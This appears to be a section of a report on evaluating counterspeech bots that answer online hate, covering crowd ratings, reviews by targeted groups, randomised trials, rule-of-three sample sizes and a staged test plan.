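Crowd ratings measure, at best, how replies look to bystanders. In Cima and colleagues' experiment, 4,797 people rated 140 replies, with about 480 ratings for each. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply found the base model's replies more suitable as counterspeech and more likely to persuade the comment's author when its prompt included earlier messages and the author's past comments. Raters who also saw the context found the replies significantly more likely to persuade the author when the prompt included only the earlier messages. The four fine-tuned versions scored worse than the plain base model on everything except sounding human.

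The raters were guessing how somebody else would react, so their ratings aren't evidence that any reply persuaded anyone. Agreement between raters averaged 0.004, barely above chance, so one person's rating is almost useless for judging a particular reply, although averages over thousands of people can still distinguish one version from another. Older raters tended to give lower scores for persuasiveness, so the choice of raters also affects the results.

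The researchers' method of choosing the 140 replies excluded every toxic one. For each version, they took the 20 replies closest to its average on the automatic scores, because they wanted typical examples. Toxic replies are far from the average, and the highest toxicity score in the sample was 0.41. The raters did see the most common failure, since many replies in the sample had no moderating message. A test for abuse should instead have people read both a random sample and the most extreme replies, such as those with the highest toxicity scores.

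The wording of the questions also matters. In *What Makes Good Counterspeech?* (Zheng, Ross and Magdy, 2023), participants rated replies from three kinds of system, and their preferences followed the quality of the replies rather than how effective they thought the replies would be. Asking people which reply they prefer may therefore favour good writing, even when they doubt that it would work.

### Reviews by targets and practitioners

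Raters from the group under attack can notice problems that others miss, such as sympathy for the attacker or a defence that repeats a stereotype. Including such raters allowed Damo and colleagues to notice that targeted groups might find replies without evidence less effective than other people do.

Staff of anti-hate organisations can judge whether a post needs a reply and whether answering might expose the target to more abuse. Researchers often do without their advice, and Dinkar and colleagues conclude that counterspeech research is drifting away from the needs of the people most affected. Part of the problem is access to experts. Jones and colleagues, for example, used crowd workers because they couldn't recruit any.

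These reviewers can't predict how a recipient will behave, and no panel represents everyone in a group. They also have to read a lot of abuse directed at people like themselves. It makes sense to remove the obviously bad replies first and save the reviewers' time for the difficult cases.

### Predictions, simulations and trials

Models that predict hostility from a reply's wording, such as those Hong and colleagues used as rewards, are too inaccurate to show that a reply is safe. They can still help reviewers decide which replies to read first.

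Simulated users are useful for testing the bot's own behaviour. A script can insult the bot for ten turns, and a classifier or a reader can then check whether the bot's tone gets worse. The script doesn't need to react realistically, because only the bot is being tested. Simulations are much less useful for predicting whether the bot will calm people down, since models playing the aggressor have made peace far too easily.

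Only a trial with real recipients can measure escalation or backfire, and such trials are rare. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of the field, found just one study that had measured the practical effect of generated replies. The later trial by Bär and colleagues is valuable because its tailored replies had passed a check for tone and still didn't clearly help.

Trials need many participants to detect moderate harm. Suppose that 20% of people who get no reply post more hate in the same thread. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, a trial needs about 1,100 people in each group. With 400 in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 29% or more. A small trial that finds no significant harm has ruled out only large effects.

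### How many clean replies are enough

A short test can easily miss a rare failure. If a system writes an abusive reply with probability p, and each trial is independent, then the chance that n replies are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a test of n independent replies finds no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the rate p that would give a 5% chance of seeing none. For large n, p is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

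Cima and colleagues' base model wrote no toxic replies in 128 attempts. By the rule of three (3/128), the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, or 2,300 toxic replies in every 100,000.

| Replies tested, all clean | Highest plausible rate | Abusive replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | 2,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

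To show that the rate of abusive replies is below 0.1%, a developer needs to check about 3,000 replies and find no abusive ones. If one is abusive, the developer needs about 4,700 replies in total to support the same claim.

These figures hold only if the check catches every abusive reply. If a classifier catches only half of them, finding no abuse in 3,000 replies supports a limit of 0.2%, and the developer needs 6,000 replies to support a limit of 0.1%. People could read 3,000 replies in about 17 hours at 20 seconds each, which is practical for an organisation that plans to publish 100,000.

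The posts also have to resemble those the system will answer in use. Cima and colleagues' 128 comments came from only 35 threads, and their models wrote one reply to each. Language models usually vary their answers, so a clean first reply doesn't show that the tenth will be clean. But ten replies to each of 300 posts can be weaker evidence than one reply to each of 3,000 posts. The limit is 1% if certain posts always trigger abuse and others never do, because the extra replies then add no information, and 0.1% if abuse is equally likely for every post. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

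### A staged test plan

Each stage in this plan exposes more people to the system's mistakes than the one before, so a system should pass each stage before starting the next.

The developer first tests the system on a few hundred posts it is likely to mishandle, without publishing the replies. The posts should include sarcastic hate, sarcastic attacks on hate, politely worded hate and instructions to the bot to insult somebody. They should also include harmless posts that detectors tend to flag, such as posts with reclaimed slurs, posts in African American English and targets' accounts of being abused. The system should not reply to these harmless posts. The failure rate will be higher than in normal use, so this stage is for finding faults, not for estimating how common they are.

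**Repeated sampling.** The system then answers at least 3,000 different posts drawn at random from those it would flag in use, and people read the replies. It also answers 100 of the hard posts 50 times each. If a post triggers an abusive reply 2% of the time, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one, compared with 2% for a single attempt.

The developer next tests the bot in conversations where the other person replies with hostility, using lines from real arguments where possible. Some of these conversations should include a person whom the bot has wrongly accused and who objects, for example by saying "I was quoting what he called me". The bot should then apologise once and leave the conversation. Readers compare the bot's first and last replies to see whether it became more hostile. The developer also checks that the bot stops when somebody blocks it, and does a dry run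 to count the replies each person would get.

Paid reviewers from the attacked groups and from anti-hate organisations read a mixture of random, extreme and borderline generated replies. Unlabelled human replies should be mixed in so reviewers judge the text and not its origin. Reviewers should be able to veto a type of reply, even if other readers like it.

Finally, the developer runs a small randomised trial with 800 people who have just posted hate. A person confirms that each post is hateful, and 400 of the posters, chosen at random, get a reply. Only one person per thread should take part, because otherwise people in the control group might read a reply meant for somebody else. The replies should carry the same bot label as in normal use. Researchers record hostility from everyone in the thread, and follow the recipients' posts, total activity and suspensions for at least a month.

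The team has to write the stopping rules before the first reply goes out. One abusive reply could pause the trial while somebody investigates, and a second could end it. This rule would end a trial of 400 replies about 6% of the time if the true rate of abuse is 0.1%, and more than 99% of the time if the rate is 2%. A threat, or a reply that reveals private information, should end the trial at once.

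The team should also compare the groups on dates fixed in advance, because with daily checks an alarming difference is likely to appear by chance eventually. It can reasonably stop the test because of harm on weaker evidence than it would need to claim a benefit. If the developer later changes the model, the prompt or the classifier, the earlier results no longer apply to the system in use, and testing starts again with the hard cases.
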